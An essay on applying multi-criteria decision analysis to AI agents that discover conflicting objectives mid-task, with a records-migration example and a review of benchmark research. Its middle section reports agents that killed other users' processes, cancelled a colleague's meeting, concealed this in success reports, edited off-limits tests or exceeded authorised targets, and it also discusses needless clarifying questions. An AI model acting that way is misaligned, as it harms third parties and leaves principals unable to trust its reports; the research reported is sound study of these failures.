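# How AI agents can resolve conflicts among objectives they discover mid-task

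## The problem and the basic ideas of decision analysis

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of formal methods for comparing options when several goals matter and no option is best on all of them. Governments use it to compare policies, road routes and water projects. AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps and choose their own actions, now face the same kind of problem, but they often learn what the goals are only after they have started work. An agent may discover mid-task that a new goal conflicts with one it was already pursuing. It may then stall, or favor one goal without deliberately choosing to. Decision analysis might help it avoid both, although its inventors had human users in mind.

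### An agent moves some records

A company asks an agent to move its records to a new system, quickly and cheaply. Midway through, the agent finds that another team depends on the old system and that the move will cut that team off. It can still finish in three ways.

| Option | Working time | Cost | Outage for the other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 hours | $1,000 | 12 hours |
| B | 25 hours | $600 | 2 hours |
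| C | 40 hours | $200 | none |

The company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. An option is a course of action still open to the agent. The figures for each option exclude hours and dollars already spent, because these can't be recovered. An objective is something the decision should achieve. The objectives here are a fast move, a low cost and, since the discovery, no disruption to others. An attribute is the scale that measures success on an objective, such as hours of outage. The distance from the worst to the best level of an attribute is its impact range. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) applies this term either to the options at hand or to everything that could happen. Here the ranges are 30 hours of work, $800 and 12 hours of outage.

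One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. None of these three options dominates another, so we can't rule any of them out by dominance alone. To choose among them, someone has to decide how much of one attribute is worth giving up for more of another.

The case is invented, but personal agents often do work from instructions that leave important decisions open, as *Trilemma* (2026) observes, and must then settle conflicts on the user's behalf. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's explanation of its rules for models, says agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the world. That fairly describes what the company with the records would want, but it doesn't specify how much money the agent should spend to spare someone else an hour of outage.

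### The additive value model

The usual way to put such judgments together is the additive value model, a rule that scores each option by its weighted sum of values on the separate attributes:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x is an option and xᵢ is its level on attribute i. The function vᵢ converts that level to a value from 0 at the worst end of the impact range to 1 at the best end. The weights wᵢ add to 1. The best option is the one with the highest V.

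Suppose for simplicity that every hour and every dollar saved counts as much as the last. Option A then has a value of 1 on time and 0 on both cost and outage. Option C has 0 on time and 1 on the other two. Option B is halfway between them on time and cost, which gives it 0.5 on each, and it avoids 10 of the 12 hours of outage, which gives it 0.83. Before the discovery, only time and cost counted. If the principal weighted time at 0.7 and cost at 0.3, A scored 0.7, B 0.5 and C 0.3. So the agent was right, given its instructions, to pursue A, which cuts the other team off for 12 hours.

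Marttunen and colleagues describe weights in this model as scaling factors tied to the impact range of each attribute, so a weight of 0.7 on time does not mean that time is in general more important than money. In the records case, the weights mean that saving 30 hours is worth seven-thirds as much as saving $800, or about $62 an hour. If the slowest option took 400 hours instead of 40, the same weight would imply a far lower dollar value per hour. Decision analysts use the term "swing weights" for weights that take these ranges into account.

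The straight lines are also an assumption. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, gives the example of an emergency call system in which going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value out of 100, while going from 180 to 200 adds about 10. Outages may well curve the other way, since the other team might hardly notice the first hour while the tenth seriously disrupts its work. The guide scores value from 0 to 100, but the choice of scale makes no substantive difference. It also leaves cost out of the weighted sum and compares it with total benefit at the end, so that the result fits with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The records case treats cost as an attribute because the principal named it as one of two things to care about.

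The Government Analysis Function describes MCDA as prescriptive, meaning that it identifies what a decision maker should choose to be consistent with preferences they have already stated. An agent can easily do the arithmetic, but it lacks the preferences that count, which are the principal's.

### When adding is legitimate

Adding up separate scores makes sense only under a condition called preferential independence. If two options have the same level on some attribute, changing that level equally for both should never change which option is better. Bouyssou and Pirlot show how easily this condition fails in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, using meals described by their main course and wine. Most gourmets prefer red wine to white with beef, and white to red with fish. Adding a score for the main course to a score for the wine cannot reproduce these preferences, because the value of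 the wine depends on the main course.

With three or more attributes, the condition also covers trade-offs. The amount the principal would pay to save an hour must be the same whether the other team is offline for 12 hours or not at all. This could easily be false, because if the other team has to wait for the whole move to finish before it can catch up on its own work, an hour saved is worth more after an outage. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to listen for the words "it depends", because a person who will not state a preference until they know the level of some other attribute has probably found a violation of the condition.

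Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame such failures almost entirely on badly chosen attributes. Someone who wants steak tomorrow only because there is pizza today cares about variety, so variety should be its own attribute. In the records case, the agent could replace hours of outage with total working hours lost by the other team. But Bouyssou and Pirlot also stress that it is easy to find examples where independence does not hold, and Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, call criteria that are not truly independent a serious trap for the unwary analyst. An agent working alone is more likely to fall into this trap than an analyst in a meeting, because it has to notice the dependence without anyone else to point it out.

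### Paralysis and arbitrariness

An agent can fail at such a choice in two opposite ways, and both need definitions that an observer could check.

Paralysis is delay, questioning or deliberation whose cost exceeds the expected improvement in the choice. If each hour of waiting costs the company $50 and the agent spends five hours comparing A, B and C, those hours were paralysis unless the agent could expect them to improve the outcome by at least $250. An observer can estimate the improvement by running the agent on many similar cases and cutting its deliberation short at different points. If its choices stop improving after ten minutes, the remaining hours did not improve them. A question that changed nothing may still have been worth asking if, beforehand, the agent could expect the answer to help enough.

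A consequential choice is arbitrary if it depends on features that give no reason for it. We can detect this by keeping the facts the same and changing something irrelevant, such as by mentioning cost before time or swapping the labels on A and C. If the agent now cuts off the other team when it did not before, its choice depended on the order or the label. A single run cannot reveal this, and neither can the agent's explanation of its choice, which may sound equally sensible both times.

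The quickest way to prevent paralysis is to give the agent a rule that always returns an answer, such as taking the first acceptable option on the list. Such a rule is quick because it ignores most of the facts, but this also means its answers can depend on irrelevant ones. Forbidding the agent to act without sufficient reason is the quickest way to prevent arbitrary choices, but it leaves the agent waiting whenever the reasons are balanced or missing. An agent can also fail in both ways, for example by deliberating for five hours and then taking the first option on the list.

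The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, contains a rule of each type. No user or developer can override its highest-level principles, and when two of these conflict, the model should "default to inaction". When two instructions of equal authority conflict, the model should follow the later one. (OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026; the summary of changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions neither rule.) The first rule is defensible because most of the highest-level principles are prohibitions, which doing nothing usually satisfies. The second is defensible because a later message often records a change of mind. It becomes arbitrary when the order carries no such information, for example when a manager types two wishes in whatever order they came to mind.

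Choosing at random is sometimes reasonable. If an agent has two folders to copy and the order makes no difference, it may as well toss a coin, because looking for a reason to prefer one order would take more effort than it could save. But suppose the company had weighted time and cost equally. Before the discovery, A, B and C would each have scored exactly 0.5, and a random draw among them would have looked just as harmless, despite a one-in-three chance of cutting off the other team for 12 hours. Options that tie on an incomplete list of objectives may not tie on the full list, and the more there is at stake, the more effort it is worth spending to find out.

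Another problem with settling a grave choice by random draw is that the only honest explanation for the people who lose is that the draw came out that way. They cannot dispute or correct that explanation, as they could a claim that their outage would do little damage. Even a tie that survives careful checking may be between incommensurable options, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good.

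### Finding out halfway

Textbook decision analysis starts with a complete list of objectives and then considers the options. The agent with the records encounters options before it knows all its objectives, which changes the problem in several ways.

The original weights, 0.7 for time and 0.3 for cost, already add up to 1, so a literal reading gives the outage a weight of zero. The principal almost certainly didn't intend this, since nobody had thought of the other team. If preferential independence holds and the ranges for time and cost stay the same, an hour is still worth about $62, and the agent can shrink both old weights to add a third while keeping them in the ratio of seven to three. A remains the best option if the outage's weight is below about 0.19, B is best from there to about 0.55, and C is best above that. The agent cannot tell from the instructions which of these ranges the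 principal would choose, or whether the outage is open to trade at all rather than a constraint, a requirement that success elsewhere cannot make up for.

The agent has also already taken some actions. With half the records in the new system, stopping leaves the company's data split between two places rather than restoring it to its original state, and how badly it is split depends on when the agent happened to notice the problem. Defaulting to inaction can therefore be arbitrary in the middle of a task, even though it looks neutral at the start.

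The agent may also have trouble finding the right person to ask. Its principal may be asleep or in a meeting, and the outage will affect other people, whom the agent may not be able to identify. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) study agents whose task needs a resource that another task already holds. The agent's privileges let it shut the other task down but do not reveal who owns that task or whether anyone has authorised the disruption. They argue that an agent that cannot avoid the clash should explain it and let the user decide. This is good advice if a user is available to answer.

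In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent faced a conflict between obeying its owner and keeping another person's secret. It disabled its own mail server, which also deprived the owner of email, when it could have asked the other person to change their password. The paper asks who defines the set of values in such a case and acknowledges that it has no answer.

### Where the methods came from

The idea of trading one consideration against another on paper is old. Steuer and Zionts's *Short MCDM History* repeats, with some caution, a story that Benjamin Franklin wrote the arguments for a decision on one side of a sheet and those against on the other. He crossed out opposing arguments of roughly equal weight and followed whichever side had any left. The modern theory took shape in the 1960s. Howard Raiffa's personal account of the field, *Decision Analysis*, mentions a 1969 report for the RAND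 Corporation on options with many attributes, drafts of which had influenced Ralph Keeney's early work. In 1976 Keeney and Raiffa published *Decisions with multiple objectives*, which became the standard reference. Bernard Roy and colleagues in Europe had meanwhile developed ELECTRE, a rival family of methods that build a network of preferences between options.

A library's description of Keeney and Raiffa's book says it is for a "confused decision maker" who wants to probe "his true feelings". The *Brief Biography* of Keeney from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, describes the intended users as "normally intelligent people who want to think hard and systematically". Such people usually have help, and the Government Analysis Function calls for a practitioner who is both analyst and facilitator, workshops in which stakeholders challenge one another's biases, and an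 independent reviewer, especially where a bad decision would do serious damage.

Even the informal methods require someone to be available to answer questions. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant choosing among five offices on five attributes by even swaps, a technique that uses no weights. Two offices drop out early because others are better on all or nearly all attributes. The consultant then has to judge trade-offs, and says that an 8-percentage-point gain in access for clients would make up for five more minutes of commuting, and that a better level of service would justify $250 more in monthly rent. After four such answers, one office remains. If a new office comes up for rent the next day, the questions begin again, which Bouyssou and Pirlot expect to be highly frustrating. An additive value model would spare the consultant most of that because it can score a sixth office from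 the answers already given, though someone would still have to supply another weight for a sixth attribute.

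## What AI agents do now when goals collide

When an agent finds that its task conflicts with someone else's, it can stop and tell its principal. Current agents often put their own task first instead, and sometimes they never mention it. The best evidence comes from ClashBench, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues published in September 2026.

### Taking over a resource in use

ClashBench contains 268 cases. In each one, a task is already running and doing useful work when a user asks an agent to do a second task that needs the same resource. Most cases involve computer resources such as disk space, network ports and file locks. Twenty involve everyday resources, such as a meeting room or a family car.

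A broken task can look like a conflict, so Xie and colleagues ran every case to check that the conflict was real. The first task had to start properly and demonstrably hold the resource. The requested task had to succeed when the resource was free, get stuck or fall short while the first task held it, and succeed again after the first task released it. The researchers then ran an agent on each case to check that the grading worked and that the agent couldn't see the hidden grading files. They discarded any case that still failed after five rounds of repair.

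The researchers tested 17 models in Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, three harnesses, which are programs that give a model its tools and run it step by step. The agents received the user's request and the files they needed, with no warning of a conflict. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its task while the other task failed. An AI judge that read the full record of each run found deliberate interference in 57.1%, a higher figure because some agents interfered without success. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 98% of them.

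In one run, a user asked GPT-5.5 to start a training job. The agent found a live program using the graphics processor, shut it down and reported only that training was running. In another, Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for eight people. The only suitable room was reserved for a recurring team meeting, so the agent cancelled the meeting, booked the room and told the user that the invitations had been sent.

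When the agent had interfered deliberately and successfully, 31.9% of its final messages reported success without mentioning the conflict or what the agent had done about it. Xie and colleagues call this "deceptive concealment", but they don't treat it as evidence of a lasting aim to deceive. A short summary may leave something out for innocent reasons, but the user still doesn't learn that a colleague's meeting has disappeared.

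The results also depended heavily on the model. These are five of the 30 combinations of model and harness:

| Model and harness | Interfered deliberately | Finished while the other task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex | 43.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B in OpenCode | 57.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 58.7% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code | 70.2% | 61.2% |

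Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rates and Qwen3.8-Max the highest. The last column can make a weak model look better behaved than it is. Qwen3.5-9B interfered exactly as often as the average combination but completed far fewer takeovers, perhaps because it was less able to complete them.

Agents also interfered more often when both tasks needed the same name or place, such as a port or a room (84.0% of runs), than when the tasks competed for something like processor time (27.3%). An agent that is short of processor time can still run, but too slowly, so it may have less reason to remove anything.

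Xie and colleagues tried to reduce interference by adding a sentence that told agents the environment was shared and asked them to avoid affecting existing work. Deliberate interference fell by about 7 percentage points, to 49.9%, and takeovers fell by about 6, to 38.2%. The agents noticed the conflict about as often as before, but more of them then consulted the user. The words "please avoid" arguably left room for a trade-off. If the agents read the request that way, they favored their own task over the other one about half the time.

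The researchers also told agents that they were allowed to stop local processes. Interference rose by only about 8 points, so agents without permission had been acting much as if they had it.

### Three kinds of failure

An agent can mishandle a conflict in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. It may fail to notice the conflict. It may notice the conflict and resolve it without telling its principal. Or it may notice the conflict, and perhaps report it, but have no principled way to choose between the objectives.

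In ClashBench, failure to notice the conflict explains only a minority of the interference. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs and still interfered in 68.5% of those, or about 44% of all runs. In about 13% of all runs, they interfered without any explicit sign of having recognised it.

In 65.6% of the runs in which the agent reported the conflict to the user, it interfered before the user could decide. It stopped and left the decision to the user in only 19.4%.

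### Not noticing

Even a very careful agent will miss a conflict if its memory system has kept only one side of it. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep notes about their users from one session to the next. Its benchmark, TANGLE, has 541 cases in which those notes conflict and nothing in them settles which one applies. When four memory systems had to extract the notes from long conversations, the best preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases and the worst in 46.2%.

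In other cases the agent has the information, but it is hard for an observer to tell whether the agent has noticed it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 models on 201 office tasks. In 45 of the tasks the request was ambiguous, such as an order to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails fitted the description. The models had instructions to ask a short question in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of runs. The rate was 10.6% when the target stood largely alone and 76.1% when it was part of a larger structure, such as an email thread or a recurring series of meetings. The models may have missed the ambiguity more often in the complicated cases, or they may have noticed it and guessed.

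An agent that can spot one kind of conflict may miss another. *KC-Bench* (2026) covers conflicts among a user's instructions, a model's own knowledge and evidence found during the task. None of the nine models tested performed consistently across these types, and some conflicts were still unresolved when the agent acted.

Weighting methods can't help an agent that hasn't noticed a conflict, because an objective missing from the list has no weight. An objectives hierarchy, a tree that divides broad objectives into more specific ones, is more likely to help. A branch for effects on other people might have led the agent with the records to look for other users of the old system before it started.

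### Noticing and saying nothing

Models are much better at detecting conflicts than at reporting them. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added requirements that contradicted each other to 100 requests for emails, plans, stories and the like. One email, for example, had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms when asked directly whether a request contained a conflict. When it was given requests with one or two conflicts without being asked to look for them, it mentioned the problem in only 45% of replies. It asked for clarification in 36% of replies, and in the other 9% it made its own choice and said so. The gap was even wider for GPT-4o, which scored 84.9% on detection but answered without mentioning the conflict 97.5% of the time.

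This doesn't quite prove that the models kept quiet about conflicts they had noticed, because only the detection test told them to look for one. ClashBench provides stronger evidence, since its judge checked each run's record for both recognition and interference. Anthropic also found that its Claude model Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that the model's internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive.

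A prompt can make models point out conflicts, but it can also make them stop to ask needless questions. He and colleagues told models to check for conflicts and ask about any they found. On requests with one conflict, the share that GPT-4o answered without mentioning the conflict fell from 97% to 4%. But it also began asking for clarification on 40% of the requests that contained no conflict, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so on 22%. Newer models may strike a better balance.

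Decision analysis can help here by having an agent write down its options, objectives and weights in a record that its principal can check. In the meeting room case, that record would list the cancelled team meeting. But an agent could keep the record to itself, so its developer would also have to require it to show the record to the user.

### Choosing without a reason

When an agent has no principled way to choose between conflicting goals, its choice will depend on something else, often the order of the words. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this with WhoWins, a set of 1,080 scenarios. Each contains instructions that no single reply can satisfy together, such as two lines that name different files to write to. To reveal arbitrary choices, the researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only how the instructions reached the model.

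The study collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first one between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the configuration. That range fell to between 23% and 63% when the lines came in separate messages.

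Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should follow the later of two conflicting instructions that have equal authority. But when both instructions were in a single message, even OpenAI's open-weight models followed the first one about three times in four.

The operator, the business that deploys a model, normally puts its rules in a system message, which is supposed to outrank what the user writes. Laddha and colleagues tested conflicting instructions in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file. Models followed the operator's rule less often when it was in an opening system message than when the same text came first as a labelled user message. The gap appeared in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The system message also contained the descriptions of the model's tools, so its special status may not be the cause.

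The models almost never flagged the conflict or hedged. In every configuration, they did so in at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting lines. The researchers searched for keywords, so they may have missed warnings with unusual wording. The figure also leaves out replies in which the model took no action. These made up roughly a fifth of the replies from OpenAI's two models, most often because the model asked for content it thought was missing.

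Relying on this pattern by always putting the most important instruction first would be risky, because He and colleagues found that the older models they tested were more likely to follow the later of two conflicting requirements in a request. Labelling instructions with explicit priorities works better, though not perfectly. In the best configuration that Laddha and colleagues tested, the model followed the higher-priority line in 98.5% of the replies that followed either line, and in 87.1% of all replies.

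The software around the model, called the harness, can also change the outcome. When Xie and colleagues ran the same model on the same case in Claude Code and in OpenCode, its decision about whether to interfere with the other task differed in 17.9% of comparisons. Most cases ran only once in each harness, so some of these differences are probably due to chance, which is no better a reason to shut down someone else's task than the choice of harness.

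### What fixed rules miss

A fixed rule can keep word order from deciding how an agent resolves a conflict, but TANGLE shows that such rules leave things out. Yang and colleagues tried a different rule on each of three kinds of conflicting memory.

In 193 cases, the right answer depends on context the user hasn't mentioned. Suppose someone likes quiet restaurants with clients and lively ones with friends, and asks for a table tonight. A majority rule picks whichever preference has more entries in memory. The count reflects how often the user has eaten with each group, but the agent needs to know who is coming tonight. Majority voting was also fragile, since the preferences tied in 28% of these cases and differed by at most one entry in 71.5%.

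Another 121 cases involve habits that keep changing. If someone has started and abandoned an exercise routine four times, an agent that always relies on the latest entry will treat the current phase as permanent. In the remaining 227 cases, sources conflict. An insurer's employee, for example, may have promised an exception to the written policy by phone. An agent that always ranks written sources first would ignore the exception even if the employee had the authority to grant it.

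Yang and colleagues also tried rules that never commit to an answer. Always asking a question avoids false certainty, but it delays even low-stakes requests that the agent could safely have answered provisionally. Always listing the alternatives leaves the choice to the user.

The models did only moderately well without such rules. Two AI judges scored their answers out of 20 for qualities such as recognising the conflict and expressing the right degree of confidence. The best of the five models averaged less than 15. All five were weakest at asking for the missing information. When habits had changed over time, the models recounted the history accurately but then gave advice as if the latest phase would last.

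As an alternative, Yang and colleagues had the model choose among six actions before writing its answer. It could commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask a question, verify, defer, or propose a trial that the user could reverse. They instructed it to take the least cautious action the evidence justified, and to be more careful when a mistake would be more serious. This made the confidence of all three tested models better suited to the evidence, although Gemini 3.1 Pro improved little overall. Some improvement was to be expected, because the procedure explicitly encourages the well-aimed questions and suitable caution that the scoring rewards.

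Decision analysis has the most to offer an agent that has no principled way to choose, but which part of it helps depends on the conflict. Swing weights suit two legitimate objectives when the principal would give up some of one for more of the other. They don't help an agent choose tonight's restaurant, because there the agent lacks a fact. The relevant idea in that case is the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. If two people give incompatible orders, someone first has to settle whose order counts.

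The records case contains all three problems. The company has to weigh its own time and money against the outage, the agent doesn't know how much harm the outage would do, and the company may have no right to impose an outage on the other team.

### Planted conflicts

Researchers planted almost all the conflicts in these studies, usually with grading in mind. In ClashBench, the correct behavior is to leave the other task alone unless someone has authorised the agent to disturb it. That is a sensible default, but the scores don't reflect how much either task matters, and an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score on both main measures. Likewise, in the ambiguous office tasks, asking is always correct and has no downside.

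These benchmarks are therefore much better at detecting agents that act too freely than agents that stall. Apart from the needless questions in ConInstruct, they contain little evidence about stalling. They also don't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary work, which is why Xie and colleagues describe ClashBench as a stress test.

WhoWins is also simplified in that most of its instructions are a single line written by an AI model and many of the choices are trivial, such as which style a program uses to name a field. A model that settles such a choice by word order may do no harm. The same models might be more careful with a 12-hour outage, although the results from ClashBench are not reassuring.

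### Models released in autumn 2026

The models in ClashBench date from August 2026 or earlier. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed results for newer models. It tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents give false or outdated reports or hold on to shared resources. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, did best. It met about two-thirds of the individual requirements on average, but met all of them in only 28.7% of tasks.

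Across all the models, success was 28.1% on tasks that only required investigating a conflict and 11.0% on tasks that also required fixing the problem. Even the strongest models failed at more than 58% of closing steps, such as releasing a shared lock. However, the instructions in these tasks point out the contradiction, and each task has a hidden fact that resolves it. The agents had to find that fact and then carry out the repair properly, and weighting the objectives better wouldn't have helped them with either.

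Newer models seem better at staying within limits. After a serious incident in July 2026 involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did in the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often for the more serious kinds of misbehavior.

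Anthropic reports that its monitoring of models from September 2026 found violations in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The violations served the user's task rather than any independent goal of the model, which fits the pattern in ClashBench. The two rates aren't comparable, because every ClashBench case contains a conflict, unlike most everyday work.

Models from different companies still behave differently under the same pressure. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash software repairs in which one required test contradicted the correct behavior, so the models could pass only by editing a test file that was off limits. Each model handled this conflict differently, so a company that switches models may unintentionally change how its agents resolve conflicts.

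OpenAI also says that Astra fills in routine gaps itself and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, which is close to what a decision analyst would advise. But the test with the authorised target measures something narrower, since a model can pass it just by staying within a fixed limit. The agent with the records had authority to move them from the start. It could stay within that authority and still not know whether the company would accept a 12-hour outage for another team in order to finish 30 hours sooner.

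## Finding missing objectives and placing them in a hierarchy

A decision analyst who heard about the outage would ask why the company cares about it, and why the company wants the move to be fast and cheap, before asking how much avoiding each hour of outage is worth. Sometimes the answers remove the conflict. Suppose the company wants a fast move only because its contract for the old system ends in a month. All three options finish well before then, so speed no longer matters to the choice. Option C costs least and causes no outage, so it dominates the others.

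### Values first

Ralph Keeney calls this approach value-focused thinking. Most people instead find some options first and then ask what is good or bad about each. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Keeney calls that order backward, because options matter only as ways of achieving something. For example, people who develop air pollution standards have usually judged them by parts per million of various pollutants. Asking the people affected what they care about would also bring up health, visibility and jobs.

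In *Value-Focused Thinking*, an introduction for the oil and gas industry, Keeney suggests writing a wish list of everything you hope to achieve, then trying to double its length. To find more items, you can ask what is good or bad about a real or imaginary option, or look for hints in the organisation's mission statement. You then turn each item into an objective with a verb and an object, such as "avoid pollution of the aquifer", and ask why you care about it.

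An agent halfway through a task has already started on an option, so it can't work out all its values before considering options. But Keeney expects people to go back and forth between the two, and an agent can do the same when it discovers something. If an option looks bad for a reason that isn't on the agent's list of objectives, the list is missing an objective.

### Asking why it matters

Asking why each objective matters separates means objectives from fundamental ones. In Keeney's example of a company that wants an oil pipeline, following safety procedures matters because it leads to sound construction, which prevents accidents. Preventing accidents matters partly because accidents kill people. Nobody needs a further reason to avoid deaths, so avoiding them is a fundamental objective and the others are means.

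Only fundamental objectives belong in the additive value model. Including a means objective or a duplicate counts the same consequence twice. Suppose the outage has a weight of 0.15, and time and cost share the rest in the usual ratio of seven to three. Option A then scores 0.595 and option B scores 0.55. Now suppose the agent adds "few complaints from the other team" with the same weight as the outage, and complaints rise in proportion to the hours offline. B's score rises to 0.675 and B now ranks first, even though neither the options nor what the company wants has changed.

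*Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four questions from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly. "Why is that important?" leads from a means toward an end, and "How can this objective be achieved?" leads back to the means. "What do you mean by that?" breaks a vague objective into parts, and "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" leads from a part to the broader objective.

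The answers depend on the person. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) points out that some people study only to earn a higher salary, while others enjoy knowing the subject. "Increase my knowledge" is a means objective for the first group and a fundamental one for the second. Similarly, the agent with the records can't tell from the word "quickly" whether speed is valuable in itself or just a way to meet a deadline.

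The answers also depend on how wide the decision is. According to a summary of Keeney's 1992 book, also called *Value-Focused Thinking*, fundamental objectives should match the decision context, meaning the options open to the decision maker. The context for an objective should include everything the decision maker could do to affect it. Almost everything a company does can be traced to profit by repeatedly asking why, but an agent asked only to move some records shouldn't make maximising profit its objective, because it would then have to consider raising prices or dismissing staff. It should stop asking why once the answers go beyond what the company gave it to decide.

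### Building the hierarchy

The analyst then arranges the fundamental objectives in a tree. For the records, it might look like this:

- Move the records well
  - Use little of the company's time and money
    - Working time, in hours
    - Cost, in dollars
  - Avoid disrupting other people's work
    - Outage for the other team, in hours

Each lower objective in the tree is part of the one above it, and each branch ends in something the agent can measure. Means objectives go in a separate diagram, a means-ends network, whose arrows show which objectives help achieve others. The tree gives the agent a list of things to find out about every option. It also gives the principal a short summary of what is at stake, which here is a tradeoff between the company's own resources and other people's work.

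Morton and Fasolo describe two ways to build such a tree. An analyst can work from the top down, starting with broad objectives and asking how to achieve them, or from the bottom up, starting with the options and looking for differences between them that matter to the decision maker. Morton and Fasolo suspect that top-down work produces general objectives that are hard to relate to the options, while bottom-up work produces objectives that fit the problem but don't carry over to the next one. An agent that discovers an outage is working from the bottom up. It should still add the broader objective, "avoid disrupting other people's work", because that may prompt it to check whether other teams are affected.

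Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, list the textbook tests for a good hierarchy. It should be complete, covering every important consequence, and non-redundant, counting each consequence once. Someone must be able to measure how well an option does on every objective. The set should also be concise and easy for any interested person to understand, and an additive model also needs preferential independence. The company's original list of time and cost arguably failed only the completeness test, the one nobody can check just by reading the list.

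### How much people leave out

People list their objectives incompletely even when the decision is their own. Bond and colleagues asked 84 MBA students to imagine that they had not yet chosen a business school and to write down every objective relevant to the choice. The students then ticked the objectives that were relevant to them on a master list of 28, marked which of these matched something they had already written, and ranked their top ten.

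The 62 students who completed the task correctly had listed 7.4 objectives on average. On the master list, they recognised an average of 7.6 relevant objectives that they had missed and 6.0 that matched their own, as some of what they had written wasn't on the list. Many of the missed objectives were important. 71% of the students had missed at least one of their own top five, and 10% had missed their most important one.

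Students might have ranked their own ideas higher out of pride, or ranked the missed ones higher because they noticed how many there were. So in a repeat of the study, executive MBA students ranked the objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The results were worse, with 79% having missed at least one of their top five objectives and 35% having missed the most important one.

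More time didn't solve the problem either. In another study, 28 students looking for summer internships had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people. On average, they listed 6.8 objectives and missed 7.9 relevant ones. They rated the missed ones 6.8 out of 9 for importance and their own 7.4. A decoy objective that no student had mentioned scored only 2.9, so they weren't just approving whatever they saw.

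Executives at one company also missed many of the company's objectives. In 1995 Keeney began working with Seagate Software, which the disk-drive maker Seagate was assembling from about a dozen acquisitions. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about groups such as customers and shareholders, and sent each of them a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the executives agreed that it represented what the company wanted. On average, each had named only 14 of them. All 12 had named objectives for the software organisation, six had named one for customers, and only one had mentioned society. The instruction to move the records similarly covers what the company wants for itself and leaves out the effect on anyone else.

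Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a longer list leads to a better decision. An agent should still assume that its instructions probably omit some objectives, because a principal has no master list to check and rarely spends a week thinking about a request. Discovering an objective late is therefore normal, and doesn't necessarily mean that the principal was careless or that the agent misread the request.

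### Which prompts help

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, studied why people miss objectives and how to help them find more. One cause is that people concentrate on a few kinds of objective. In one of the earlier studies, students listed an average of 2.60 objectives in the category they covered best and 0.58 in the one they covered worst, whereas an even spread would have given 1.84 and 1.36.

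The researchers then asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship and gave them a second chance to add more. The students had listed 6.39 on average at the first attempt. What they added depended on the request:

| Request | Objectives added on average |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
| Add any more, after a warning that people usually list less than half | 2.77 |
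| The same warning, and add at least three | 3.08 |
| The same warning, and add at least six | 3.90 |
| The same warning, and add at least nine | 4.87 |
| The same warning, with four categories to consider | 3.56 |

When students were simply asked to review their list, four in five added nothing. The warning made the biggest difference. Students given higher targets came up with more objectives, and across all the requests, students rated their additions about as important as their original objectives.

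In another experiment, students who saw four sample objectives for choosing a business school, three of them about reputation or ranking, missed more relevant objectives than students who had no help (10.8 against 7.9). Students who received categories instead wrote longer lists than those without help (12.7 objectives against 9.2), but missed the same number of relevant objectives (7.9). A heading such as "effects on other people" may therefore not be enough to make an agent find the other team. Categories seem to help more when they come with a second attempt. Doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed 7.25 objectives unaided, then added 4.5 when they went back over the question category by category.

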